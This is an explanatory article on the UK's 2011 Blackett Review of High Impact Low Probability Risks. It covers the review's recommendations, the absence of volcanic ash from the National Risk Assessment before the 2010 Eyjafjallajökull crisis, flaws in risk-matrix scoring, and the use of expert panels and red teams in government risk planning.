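# The 2011 Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks

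## What was the 2011 Blackett review?

The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* is a British government report on how ministries should find, assess, manage and communicate the risks of events that are unlikely in any given year but would do very great harm if they happened. Its examples include a storm surge that overtops the Thames Barrier and severe space weather, the solar storms that can disable power grids and satellites. Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientist, convened a panel of outside experts on the subject in autumn 2010, a few months after ash from an Icelandic volcano had closed UK airspace and caught the government almost completely unprepared. Officials turned the panel's discussions into a short report with eleven recommendations, some for every department and some for the Cabinet Office, which supports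 the Prime Minister and coordinates emergency planning.

### The chief scientist and the Blackett format

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) is the senior scientist who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Beddington held the post from 2008 to 2013. The GCSA heads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which was then a semi-autonomous part of the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, according to GO-Science's *Annual Review 2010-11*. Every major department that relied on science also had its own chief scientific adviser, and these advisers worked together under the GCSA on questions that involved more than one department.

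Leading that network gave Beddington no command over departments. Wainwright (2023), then the director of GO-Science, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his office offers guidance on how to obtain and use scientific advice, and that each department decides how to apply it. He cited the 2011 review as an example of this guidance. A Blackett review therefore does not bind departments, though a GCSA can use it to persuade them.

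Beddington set up the Blackett reviews to put specific scientific or technical questions, mostly about security, to people in universities and industry. In a standard review, a panel of 10 to 12 experts answers one well-defined question or a small set of them. A few government figures, such as departmental chief scientific advisers, also attend. Beddington chaired two panels in 2010, first on cyber security and then on rare, severe risks. Later reviews went well beyond security, and GO-Science's list includes ones on financial technology, quantum technologies, the Internet of things and the UK service economy.

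### The risk assessments under review

UK emergency planning is based on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defines an emergency and requires local responders to assess local risks and keep registers of them. Three national documents with easily confused names sit above these local registers.

The National Risk Assessment (NRA) was the classified ranking of possible civil emergencies in use at the time of the review. According to *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), given to the Covid-19 Inquiry on behalf of the Cabinet Office, the NRA covered domestic emergencies over a five-year period and was produced by the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Each year departments proposed scenarios and scored them for likelihood and impact, and officials plotted the results on a grid. Ministers could then decide which capabilities to pay for, and local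 planners could see what to prepare for. The NRA was meant to be a representative set of dangers, not a complete list. Each was described as a "reasonable worst case", the most severe version that planners treated as plausible, and the rules excluded scenarios that departments judged extremely unlikely.

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version, which the Cabinet Office first issued in 2008. Its early editions placed types of emergency, such as pandemic disease, coastal flooding and attacks on crowded places, relative to one another on the same kind of grid. The Cabinet Office left numbers off the axes to avoid suggesting more accuracy than the underlying judgements had.

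The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), also classified, began in 2010 as a separate exercise. It covered national security more broadly, including international risks, over a 20-year period. From 2019, the Cabinet Office combined it with the NRA under the NSRA's name, so recent documents refer to the NSRA where the Blackett report refers to the NRA.

### Commission and question

The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned the review, and Treasury representatives took part. The panel's task was to advise on how government could "minimise strategic surprises from high impact low probability risks". A strategic surprise here means a shock that reaches government without effective warning and is large enough to upset national plans.

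Beddington had his own reasons to want such a review. In the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), he said in December 2020 that the GCSA's part in the national assessment was "really very minor" when he took up the post, and that he began to "make fusses" about it as emergencies occurred. The Blackett panel was already at work by March 2011, when MPs on the Commons Science and Technology Committee also complained of the GCSA's detachment from the assessment, as UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) records.

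GO-Science's annual review described the panel's subject as "black swan" events. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning* (2012) used the same label for events that are rare, extremely damaging and predictable only in retrospect. The label does not fit the finished report very well. The report's main text says that wide, structured consultation with experts can identify most high impact low probability risks and characterise their likelihood. On that view, many strategic surprises are surprises only to government, because specialists' knowledge does not reach planners. The report also acknowledges risks that almost no expert would foresee, but gives them less space.

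### The panel

The report lists thirteen panel members, one more than the format's usual maximum, and gives their names without their posts. Several worked in pricing and modelling catastrophes. Trevor Maynard worked at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and Andrew Coburn directed the external advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. Gordon Woo worked on the mathematics of natural catastrophes. Willy Aspinall was a volcanologist known for methods of combining expert judgements, and David Spiegelhalter was a statistician who held a Cambridge chair in the public understanding of risk. Patrick Godfrey, Scott Steedman and Dougal Goodman were engineers, and Goodman was also a visiting professor at Cranfield University's Risk Centre. Judith Petts and Peter Taylor-Gooby were social scientists. The other members were David Ball, Philip Bond and Richard Anderson.

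Two of them, Goodman and Spiegelhalter, gave their views early on, at a discussion with Beddington at the Royal Society on 10 November 2010. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (2010) summarises the discussion. Goodman thought government had much to learn from industry. He pointed out that Lloyd's made its underwriting syndicates test whether they could survive specified disasters, including a London flood that might cost £6.2 billion in total. Spiegelhalter also valued the insurers' models, but warned that risks of this kind lie at the limits of science, that the difficulty was quantifying them, and that analysts could take quantification too far. The report reflects both views. It recommends probabilistic methods and also devotes several pages to ways of acknowledging that a probability is not really known.

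The choice of cases also reflects the panel's background. Most are volcanoes, earthquakes, floods and nuclear accidents, and the review presents Lloyd's disaster scenarios as a model of good practice. It mentions pandemics mainly in passing, for instance as a reason for a travel ban.

The report was written by a GO-Science team of four (Chris McFee, Miles Elsden, Richard Meadows and Elizabeth Surkovic), not by the panel members, and drew on the panel's discussions and material that members supplied. Its conclusion credits the panel with identifying the recommendations and describes the members' role as peer review of existing practice. Because officials chose the wording, readers cannot safely attribute a sentence to a particular expert. The annexes have a more individual voice than the main text. One, on scientists' fear of being wrong, draws heavily on volcanology, and another presents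 a technique that Godfrey had helped to develop.

### Timetable and the two dates

The panel met three times over nine months, which puts the end of its work around mid-2011. The text mentions the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 and cites an article dated 1 June 2011, so drafting continued until at least then. The review was still unpublished on 15 September 2011, when the MPs Gavin Barwell and Stephen Metcalfe asked a minister when they might hear the results, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011).

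This delay explains why the review has two dates. The report's back page has a 2011 Crown copyright notice, and most people who cite it use that year. The government's web page, *High impact low probability risks* (2012), gives the publication date as 13 January 2012. Cambridge Judge Business School's notice, dated 1 January 2012, also describes the report as appearing that month.

### The eleven recommendations

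The report follows the usual cycle of risk management, from identifying a risk to communicating it. Most of its recommendations appear both in a numbered list in the executive summary and at the end of the relevant section. The table keeps the summary's numbers but groups the recommendations by stage of the cycle.

| Stage | No. | Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 1 | Make greater use of external experts to inform assumptions, judgements and analyses about risk | All departments |
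| Finding | 3 | Improve warning systems so that they detect early signs of rare, severe risks, using work in government, universities and industry | All departments |
| Finding | 8 | Strengthen scrutiny of the NRA by scientific, analytical and technical experts | Cabinet Office |
| Finding | 9 | Encourage departments to keep a current database of experts for the NRA risks they own | Cabinet Office |
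| Assessing | 5 | Use probabilistic analysis, where it is available, to evaluate defined scenarios and inform decisions on significant risks | All departments |
| Assessing | 10 | Encourage departments to consider supplementary ways of judging likelihood and impact in the NRA | Cabinet Office |
| Assessing | 11 | Work with departments and experts to consider linked or compounding risks in contingency planning | Cabinet Office |
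| Managing | 2 | Continue to strike the best balance of resources between these risks and others | All departments |
| Managing | 4 | Review the means of assessing whether risk mitigation strategies are effective | All departments |
| Managing | 6 | Strengthen the mechanisms for reviewing risks, and include near misses | All departments |
| Communicating | 7 | Work more closely with risk communication experts and behavioural scientists on internal and external communication | All departments |

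Probabilistic analysis estimates how likely different levels of loss are across a range of possible events, whereas a simpler method would examine a single worst case. Linked risks are separate harms with a common cause. Compounding risks are hazards that add to the harm in one place because one leads to another or they happen at the same time. A near miss is when a significant risk almost materialised.

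Recommendations 1 to 7 are for all departments and agencies, and 8 to 11 are for the Cabinet Office. Five of the eleven (1, 7, 8, 9 and 11) call for experts of some kind, which is consistent with the summary's main emphasis on bringing in outsiders and being ready to consider unlikely risks. The summary also calls for a larger role for social science, but only recommendation 7 directly addresses this.

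Recommendation 4 appears in the executive summary but in none of the lists that close the report's sections. Its subject fits the section on managing risk, which does advise departments to test their plans regularly through exercises. The omission seems more likely to be an editing slip than a change of mind, because the summary has at least one other inconsistency. A footnote cites pages 10 and 11 for an explanation of linked and compounding risks that is on pages 14 and 15.

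The recommendations are mildly worded. Departments should "continue" to balance resources, and the Cabinet Office should "encourage" them to "consider" other methods. No recommendation has a deadline, a budget or a test of completion, and the conclusion leaves government to assess each one in more detail. This suits a body that can only advise, but it makes it hard to tell later whether a department has carried out a recommendation. For example, a department that consults one more expert than before has, on a literal reading, complied with the first recommendation.

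### What the report does not contain

The review is about method. It does not list the worst things that could happen to Britain, rank risks, give a probability for any catastrophe, or set a numerical threshold for "high impact" or "low probability". Beddington told the Lords committee in 2020 that the idea of compiling a list of such events was implicit in the review, that he and his colleagues had begun one "in an ad hoc way", and that he would welcome something more comprehensive.

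The report also describes risk pooling, in which several parties share the cost of large claims, and risk transfer, in which a third party such as an insurer takes on the burden, but it openly leaves both aside as explicit tools for government. It does not discuss artificial intelligence.

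## Why was volcanic ash missing from the National Risk Assessment?

When ash from Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in southern Iceland, reached British airspace in April 2010, the NRA had no scenario for it. A year earlier, officials had removed the closest entry, which covered disruption to aviation from natural hazards. The MPs who investigated could not find anyone who admitted to making that decision. However, the rules departments used to choose and rank risks are public, and they made such an omission fairly easy.

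### The ash crisis of April 2010

Lava ran from the volcano's ice-free eastern flank from 20 March until 12 April 2010, according to a case study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. More than 25,000 people watched it without risk, according to OPECST (2010), the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. On 14 April an explosive eruption began under the ice at the summit, and it lasted until 22 May. For the first few hours it melted hollows in the ice and sent floods down the slopes, and then the ash began to drift south.

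Stephen Metcalfe, a member of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, later read out the first news reports in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)* (2011). Every flight in or out of the UK had stopped, airlines were cancelling 4,000 flights, and Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark had also closed their airspace. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, thought the problem could easily last another two days. Andrew Miller, the committee's chair, said in the same debate that airspace over the whole UK and many parts of Europe stayed shut for a week, stranding British travellers around the world, so the 4,000 flights include only early cancellations. The committee put the cost to the UK economy at hundreds of millions of pounds, according to UK Parliament's summary of its findings.

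The closure went on for so long because nobody could say how much ash was safe. Miller said the only guidance available was that pilots should not fly through visible ash. That rule is reasonable where aircraft can go round a cloud, but when the cloud covers most of a continent's airspace, it amounts to an order to stop flying. SASIG (2010), a group of local councils with an interest in aviation, reported that Lord Adonis, Transport Secretary during the crisis, had told the committee that the concentration of flight paths made ash a greater risk than elsewhere in the world. Asked why Britain had been so unprepared, he said that was a question for the Civil Aviation Authority, the regulator.

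Beddington thought the real error lay in the regulation. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in 2020 that its physics were "nonsensical", because damage to an engine depends on how long the aircraft flies through ash as well as on how dense the ash is. By that reasoning, an hour in thin ash might do no more harm than a few minutes in thick ash, so a sensible rule would limit total exposure. He said regulators had since taken account of density, but still not of time. They also had very little evidence for setting any limit, because aero engines cost millions of pounds and few people are willing to ruin one in an ash test. The aviation industry, the engineers and the Met Office, the national weather service, therefore debated the question while aircraft were grounded.

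In a crisis, government takes scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel assembled afresh for each event and chaired by the GCSA. Beddington (2010), in *Science advice & risk management in government*, listed three subgroups for the ash emergency, covering geology and volcanology, meteorology, and aviation engineering. Planning for ash in advance would have required the same mix of people. The NRA made this hard to arrange because it gave each risk to one department, and Beddington told the Lords that this could leave out other departments with something to contribute. Miller recalled that when the volcano on Montserrat erupted years before, a Royal Navy helicopter pilot had refused to take him any closer because the slightest dust in the engines would bring the aircraft down. The Ministry of Defence had therefore known for a long time what ash does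 to engines, but that knowledge had not reached other departments.

### What the Commons inquiry found

The committee published its report, *Scientific Advice and Evidence in Emergencies* (HC 498), on 2 March 2011. Its four case studies were volcanic ash, swine flu, space weather and cyber attacks. The committee found that officials had dropped natural disruption to aviation from the assessment in 2009 despite warnings from earth scientists.

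Two pieces of evidence support the claim about warnings, and Gavin Barwell read both out in the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, had told the committee that the eruption was not much of a surprise to volcanologists, "but somehow that message hadn't got through to Government". The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) reported that some earth scientists said they had warned government for a number of years that Icelandic eruptions could cause major disruption, and felt that officials had taken little notice. The Society's account is second-hand and names neither the scientists nor the officials. Loughlin's statement is harder to dismiss because the Geological Survey is itself a public body.

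The record of past eruptions also supports the scientists, since it shows that eruptions in Iceland are ordinary events. Beddington's slides listed 30 potentially active volcanic systems there and 205 historical eruptions, an average of 25 a century. Of these eruptions, 78% were explosive and another 13% partly so. OPECST gave a lower frequency, but still one eruption every ten years.

In November 2010, Beddington said that planners had missed the risk because the volcano had been quiet for 50 years and the pattern and frequency of air travel had changed, according to a summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology. The volcano had in fact been quiet for much longer, and the Joint Research Centre describes hundreds of years of dormancy. An assessor who looked only at Eyjafjallajökull would have found no eruptions in living memory, even though Iceland as a whole had one every few years.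 The growth of air travel also made past harm a poor guide, because an ash cloud that nobody in Britain would have noticed in 1930 could shut down a major industry in 2010.

In 2020 Beddington told the Lords more bluntly that when he became GCSA nobody had thought about any risk from Icelandic volcanoes, which he called "a very large error". His account seems to conflict with the MPs' finding that officials had taken the risk out in 2009. The most likely explanation is that the deleted entry covered natural disruption to aviation in general, and that no one had worked out what ash in particular would do. However, Metcalfe told the Commons that an earlier version of the assessment had included the eruption, though he gave no detail and could only say that it had come out "for whatever reason".

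If this is right, it weakens the committee's conclusion that government would "undoubtedly" have coped better had it listened to the scientists. In April 2010 government lacked a figure for the concentration of ash that an engine can tolerate, and a line about aviation and natural hazards in a classified document would not have supplied it. Someone would still have had to ask the regulator what its rule implied for a large ash cloud over Europe, and press the engine makers for data. There is some evidence that such work helps. When Grímsvötn erupted in Iceland in May 2011, the Civil Aviation Authority had more specific guidance and procedures ready, and Miller described the effect on airspace in Scotland and northern England as brief. The two eruptions differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

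The committee's wider complaint was about the GCSA's place in the process. Metcalfe said that members were surprised to hear from Beddington that he had no formal role in approving the NRA's contents. Smulian (2011), in *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*, wrote that they were amazed. In December 2010, the Transport Secretary responded to severe winter weather by announcing that the GCSA would look into the planning assumptions for future winters. Because severe weather was already in the NRA, the committee inferred that Beddington had had little or no input to the assessment of it. Overall, the committee concluded that government treated scientific advice as "something to reach for once an emergency happens".

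To correct this, it proposed that the Cabinet Office not sign off the NRA until the GCSA was satisfied with the science in it, that a new independent committee of scientists review the assessment, and that GO-Science move into the Cabinet Office. Part of the case for an independent committee was that the NRA was classified, so outsiders could not check it. Miller was certain that earth scientists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" had they seen the aviation entry disappear. This lack of outside scrutiny seems a better diagnosis than the one about the GCSA. A volcanologist would have questioned the 2009 deletion, but a single chief scientist with dozens of risks to approve might well have passed it without comment.

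The government gave two replies. UK Parliament's *Government response* (2011) announced the first for 17 May (HC 1042), and UK Parliament's *Government response to Scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) announced a supplementary one for 14 June (HC 1139). According to Barwell, ministers agreed that the GCSA should be more formally involved in the NRA. Miller claimed only "partial success" for the committee's proposals on this point. By September, Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, had sent Beddington the draft 2011 assessment for comment and said a scientific advice group for the NRA would be in place for the 2012 edition.

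### Did the ash crisis prompt the Blackett review?

Beddington convened the Blackett panel about six months after Eyjafjallajökull erupted, so the eruption may have prompted the review, but there is little direct evidence that it did. In his foreword to the Government Office for Science report, Beddington named the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence as its commissioners but did not mention any event behind the commission. The main text's examples include the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, the Russian drought of 2010 and the Fukushima accident. It never mentions Eyjafjallajökull, which would be surprising if the ash had prompted the review.

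Ministers did not make the connection either. Ash was one of the main subjects of the September 2011 debate, and MPs had asked Maude about the review. He discussed the review only in relation to the "reasonable worst case", a concept that had caused trouble during the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, and dealt with volcanoes separately. Beddington came closer in his 2020 evidence to the Lords. He said that he had commissioned the review, and he called the failure over Icelandic ash the clear problem of his time in office. But he made these points in answer to different questions, and his remark about pressing for change as "various emergencies occurred" refers to more than one emergency.

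The best evidence for a link is circumstantial and comes from Beddington's slides of 10 November 2010, when the panel was just beginning. He used volcanoes as his example under the heading "The Difficulties of Risk Assessment", and tried to place five of them on the government's risk matrix, with a question mark after each name. He then showed an alternative scheme by Ortwin Renn, a German scholar of risk, which judges risks on more than likelihood and impact. The same scheme appears in the finished Blackett report. It looks very much as if Beddington had ash in mind when he thought about what was wrong with the matrix.

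The 2010 eruption clearly did lead to another study. The Cabinet Office commissioned scientists from the Met Office, the British Geological Survey and several universities to examine the dangers to Britain from Icelandic eruptions, and the International Business Times reported that it did so following the 2010 eruption. Ministers, Beddington and GO-Science made no comparable statement about the Blackett review. The ash was probably one of several shocks behind the review, and perhaps the one that most persuaded Beddington. But the evidence does not establish that the ash prompted the review, particularly as it does not account for the Ministry of Defence's interest.

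### How a risk got into the assessment

Annex 2 of the Government Office for Science report describes the NRA's working rules. In the annual round, departments were to consult their chief scientific advisers and scientific advisory committees, among other experts. The public account in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2010) mentioned only expertise from departments and agencies of government. A scenario then had to pass four tests:

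1. It met the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act, for example by threatening serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the security of the UK.
2. It was not "extremely unlikely", as judged against a threshold set in advance.
3. Its impact was great enough. The rules excluded anything that local responders could manage, or that existing resources could cover.
4. It added something. Either it offered new insight into the common consequences for which government should plan, or it was a high impact risk on which someone needed to decide whether to plan specifically.

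Suggestions that failed a test, or for which there was too little evidence, went onto a "risks under review list" that officials reconsidered every year. According to the annex, in practice departments and the Cabinet Office usually had repeated discussions before deciding whether a risk qualified.

An ash cloud should have met the criteria for inclusion. The Act counts disruption of transport as damage to human welfare, and no local responder can reopen a country's airspace. Perhaps officials trying to keep the list short thought an ash cloud added nothing new, because snow or a strike can also close airports and strand passengers. This is a guess, since nobody has explained the 2009 decision. The other possible reason is that officials thought an ash cloud too unlikely.

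NRA assessors looked five years ahead. If Icelandic volcanoes erupt at random, once every four years on average (Beddington's figure), the chance of at least one eruption in five years is 1 − e^(−5/4), or 71%. If one eruption in ten sends ash over Britain, a proportion chosen only for illustration, ash arrives once in 40 years on average, and the chance of it arriving at least once in five years is 1 − e^(−5/40), or 12%. With OPECST's figure of one eruption a decade, the chances fall to 39% for an eruption and 5% for ash over Britain.

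| Illustrative assumption | At least one eruption in five years | At least one that sends ash over Britain |
|---|---|---|
| One eruption every 4 years | 71% | 12% |
| One eruption every 10 years | 39% | 5% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the proportion of one in ten, which depends on the wind as well as the volcano. A University College London report, whose conclusion appeared on the United Nations disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, found that a moderately to highly explosive Icelandic eruption, combined with the right weather, was highly likely to cause the same disruption again. The one in ten represents that weather condition. Treating eruptions as randomly timed is also a simplification, because Beddington's slides described a cycle of about 140 years in south-east Iceland's volcanism, with more activity in some decades than in others. Even so, the chance was not close to "extremely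 unlikely". If officials rejected the risk as too unlikely, they had probably estimated the chance that one particular volcano would erupt, or relied on the absence of any earlier ash crisis.

The rules also tested scenarios one at a time, which would be a problem even if every department estimated every likelihood correctly. Suppose there are a hundred independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. (The number is arbitrary, because the annex does not give the real threshold.) Over a five-year parliament, each has about a 0.5% chance of happening, and a department could reasonably call it too unlikely to plan for. But the chance that at least one of the hundred happens in that time is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, so a government that judged every risk correctly would still have a good chance of facing an event it had decided to leave out.

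Real risks are not fully independent, and those that share a cause tend to occur together. This makes the chance of at least one occurring somewhat lower, but the bad years are worse. The NRA's designers had also allowed for events missing from the list, which was only a representative sample. Planners were to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as loss of power or large numbers of casualties, so that much of the response to an unlisted event would already be in place. This is sensible for many hazards, and surely cheaper than a plan for each, but it fails when an event's main consequence is unique to it. The Civil Aviation Authority could not have learned from a flood or epidemic plan how much ash a jet engine can tolerate.

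The five-year horizon was another difficulty, because a risk that is slight over five years may be considerable over thirty. On the first set of assumptions above, the chance of an ash cloud over Britain rises from 12% over five years to 53% over thirty. The Blackett Review accepted five years as the period that planners must bear in mind, but said government should also consider its ability to adapt over the next twenty to thirty years, and gave climate change as the example.

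### Scores, scales and the matrix

Officials placed the risks that passed the tests on the matrix of likelihood and impact. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of Beddington's talk, assessors judged likelihood from historical evidence, advice, plausibility and, for attacks, the capability and intent of potential attackers. For impact, they considered economic and psychological damage, social disruption and environmental damage.

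Both scales were logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, a risk in grade 4 is ten times as bad as one in grade 3. Such scales can fit very different risks on one page, and they suit rough judgements, because an assessor only needs to get the order of magnitude right. Officials then used the matrix to sort the risks into four classes, according to how each should be treated.

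| Position on the matrix | Consequence for planning |
|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | Specific planning |
| High impact, low probability | Possibly a "more proportionate approach" with existing resources; ministers judge each case |
| Moderate: lower impact and probability | The common consequences inform general plans |
| Low: lower impact | Planning for common consequences covers it |

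The Blackett panel studied the row for high impact, low probability risks. This is the only row that leaves the outcome to ministers' discretion, so including a rare catastrophe in the NRA ensured only that ministers would consider it. Even if ash had been on the matrix in 2010, the rules would have allowed ministers to rely on existing arrangements.

Beddington was content with the matrix as a way of ranking risks and thought the logarithmic likelihood scale "perfectly sensible", but he objected to how assessors calculated the impact score. They graded several kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and took the average. He told the Lords in December 2020 that this average "is not that meaningful", pointing out that it put a disruption to electricity supply only slightly below the Covid-19 pandemic.

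Averaging scores can rank a catastrophic risk below a modest one. Suppose that assessors score five kinds of harm, and one risk scores 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 while another scores 2 on all five. The averages are 1.8 and 2.0, so the catastrophic risk ranks lower. Because the scale is logarithmic, the error is much larger than it appears. If each grade stands for ten times the harm of the one below, and grade 1 is one unit, the first risk amounts to 10,004 units of harm and the second to 50, which makes the lower-ranked risk about 200 times worse. It is questionable whether deaths, money and environmental damage can be added up in a common unit, but averaging the grades also assumes that they can. Using the highest of the five scores would avoid this particular error but would ignore harm that is widely spread.

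Lord Rees, an astronomer on the Lords committee, identified a separate problem at the top of the scale. Grade 5 was the highest grade, and he reckoned that the worst events in it were at least a hundred times more severe than those that only just qualified. Averaging cannot recover that difference, because the assessor records a 5 for all of them. This is the more serious of the two faults for high impact low probability risks, because they differ mostly at the extreme end, where the scale did not distinguish between them.

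He also complained that a fixed point on a matrix does not show change over time, when some risks, such as those from cyber attack and biotechnology, were becoming more likely every year. Beddington agreed, and said that climate change was making some hot-weather events more likely and more damaging, while the opposite was true of heavy snow. He suggested keeping the simple matrix but expanding individual points on it to show the range of possible outcomes. Sir Mark Walport, who succeeded him as GCSA, also favoured several scenarios for each risk, but warned that the result could become so complicated as to be "a complete mess".

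Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, studied the lessons of Eyjafjallajökull in *Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events*. It thought that governments might need to reconsider systems that sort events into tiers of threat and attach a specific plan to each, because there are often several steps between the event that sets off a crisis and its effects on society. This was true of the ash crisis, since the eruption hurt nobody in Britain and almost all the damage came through a safety rule and an industry's dependence on open airspace. A risk matrix can include such a risk only if someone has traced the steps beforehand and scored the result.

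### The volcanic risks in the 2011 assessment

The 2011 NRA had two volcanic entries. Maude described them to the Commons that September, and the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) confirmed that both had been added to the public register, along with severe space weather. The entries correspond to explosive and effusive eruptions, both of which Eyjafjallajökull had produced within two months. According to the UK Government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions*, an explosive eruption blasts ash and gas high into the atmosphere. An effusive eruption produces mainly lava, along with gases and particles that stay lower down.

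The explosive, ash-rich scenario was in effect a repeat of April 2010. Maude called it more likely and much less severe than the other scenario, and said volcanologists had raised their estimate of the chance of further eruptions. Later planners kept the scenario but made it less specific. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, an entry in a more recent edition of the register, assumes a large, high ash cloud and unfavourable weather but no particular volcano, which avoids limiting the assessment to one.

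The effusive, gas-rich scenario had no recent precedent. Beddington told the Lords that eruptions of this type had mostly occurred in the eighteenth century, and his slides showed that only 9% of Iceland's historical eruptions were effusive. Most effusive eruptions do little harm abroad, but Maude's scenario was severe, with toxic levels of gas both at ground level and at the altitude where aircraft fly. The scientists who studied such eruptions for the Cabinet Office warned of clouds of sulphur dioxide, extremes of heat and cold, and failed harvests. Maude rated the scenario less likely than ash, with "very significant impacts". That made it a high impact, low probability risk under the NRA's own classes, and ministers were responsible for deciding how much to prepare for it.

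## How should outside experts be used to find and challenge risks?

Volcanologists knew that eruptions in Iceland were common, but that knowledge did not reach the officials who compiled the National Risk Assessment (NRA). Three of the Blackett recommendations deal with such failures. Recommendation 1 covers greater use of outside experts, recommendation 8 covers specialist scrutiny of the NRA, and recommendation 9 covers departments' databases of experts. All three share the idea of expert challenge, in which specialists who did not write a department's risk assumptions look for faults in them.

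Recommendation 9 seems the weakest of these. It has each department choose its own critics and attaches them to risks already in the assessment. If such a database had existed in 2009, officials could have dropped the aviation entry and its experts at the same time. Recommendation 8 would have helped more, because people who read the whole assessment can ask what is missing from it. The scientific advice group that ministers promised for the 2012 edition was a step in that direction.

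### Why experts miss risks

The Government Office for Science divided risks into three kinds. The first is risks that many experts understand reasonably well but most people would never think of, such as a storm surge that overtops the Thames Barrier. The second is risks that are familiar by name but poorly understood, such as severe space weather. The third is risks that most or all experts would struggle to identify, and the review gives no example of these.

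The review holds that wide consultation, with lawyers and actuaries as well as scientists, can find most high impact low probability risks, but it cites no count of past surprises to support this. A single event can also fall into more than one of its three kinds of risk. Eruptions in Iceland were as familiar to specialists as storm surges, but the amount of ash that a jet engine can survive was as poorly understood as space weather. Foreseeing a week without flights meant combining both subjects with knowledge of the regulator's rule, which no single expert was likely to do. How foreseeable a risk is therefore depends on how much of the chain from cause to harm it includes.

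The first reason the review gives for experts' failures is gaps between disciplines. Experts may also reject evidence because it contradicts current understanding or because colleagues would think the idea absurd, and organisations sometimes ignore a problem because it looks too complex. Specialists can be wrong even within their own field. The review's example is the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, which was larger than seismologists had thought possible on that part of the fault.

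Sir David Omand of King's College London, who spoke alongside Beddington at the Royal Society in November 2010, described similar faults among intelligence analysts. The Foundation for Science and Technology's summary lists groupthink, seeing what one expects, giving too much attention to one item, and "perseveration" (keeping a theory long after the facts have undermined it). More expertise of the same kind does not cure any of these faults, and a close-knit group of specialists may suffer from them more than a loose one.

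### Surprising evidence, mixed panels and red teams

When a warning contradicts what assessors believe, they have to decide how much weight to give it. The review suggests that they ask four questions:

- How independent is each source, and how reliable?
- Is the information really surprising?
- How likely is it that the source is wrong?
- Do the surprising reports contradict one another, or do they partly or fully confirm what other sources have reported?

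Several experts' warnings are stronger evidence if the experts reached them independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor gives a danger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and that a specialist is ten times as likely to raise the alarm if it is real as if it is not. One alarm raises the chance to about 1%, and three independent alarms raise it to about 50%. But if two of the three specialists are only repeating what the first told them, the chance stays at about 1%. The earth scientists who said they had warned government about Iceland would have been a good case for checking independence, since nobody recorded how many separate warnings there were.

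To find unreported risks, the review recommends a panel drawn from many disciplines, in a setting where members can speak candidly. Members can then supply knowledge that others lack. One of the review's annexes describes a good example, though for a different purpose. In the 1960s, public health scientists expected low-tar cigarettes to be safer as long as smokers did not smoke more of them, and surveys suggested that they did not. However, manufacturers had put ventilation holes in the new cigarettes, and smokers covered the holes and puffed more often. A tobacco company's scientist could have seen that counting cigarettes was the wrong measure, so the person with the missing fact may be someone the rest of the panel has reason to distrust.

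A red team goes further, because its task is to look for weaknesses in a plan or system. The practice began in the armed forces. Applied to the NRA, a red team might have started from a consequence, such as a week with no flights, and worked backwards through everything that could cause it. The Government Office for Science gave red teaming only a few lines, suggesting that it makes organisations more robust but citing no trial in which red teams found risks that ordinary panels had missed. The argument for red teaming is plausible, and trying it costs little, but the argument rests more on military custom than on evidence.

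These methods also conflict somewhat with the review's aim of using structured consultation to produce "a suitably judicious consensus". Officials need one position on the matrix for each risk, so they need some way to combine opinions. But a panel that has to agree may persuade its one worried member to drop the kind of concern that a mixed panel is meant to bring out.

### Epistemic risk

Annex 3 describes a subtler obstacle, scientists' fear of being wrong. It uses the term "epistemic risk" for the risk of being wrong that a scientist accepts in drawing a conclusion. (A footnote in the main text defines the term as risk that arises from lack of knowledge, but the annex's definition is the useful one.) Academic scientists usually keep this risk low by refusing to go beyond their data. This works well for journals but badly when a minister must decide tonight whether to evacuate a town,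 because waiting for more data means deciding not to evacuate yet.

The annex uses a 2010 article by Mark Parascandola to explain how statistical convention reinforces this caution. A false positive, or Type I error, is a claim that an effect exists when it does not, and a false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect a real effect. Biomedical researchers commonly report an effect only if the p value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed when there is no effect, is below 0.05. This limits false positives to about one in twenty tests of effects that do not exist. It does not limit false negatives, and a stricter threshold makes them more common for a given amount of data.

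In an emergency, the balance between false alarms and missed warnings should depend on how much harm each does. Suppose that evacuating a town does 1 unit of harm, that leaving people there during an eruption does 50, and that evacuation prevents all of the harm from the eruption. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the chance of an eruption is above 2%. A volcanologist who speaks up only when an eruption is more likely than not would stay silent at 10%, when the expected harm from staying is five times the harm from evacuating. The volcanologist has made no scientific error, but has used a standard of proof suited to a different question from whether to evacuate.

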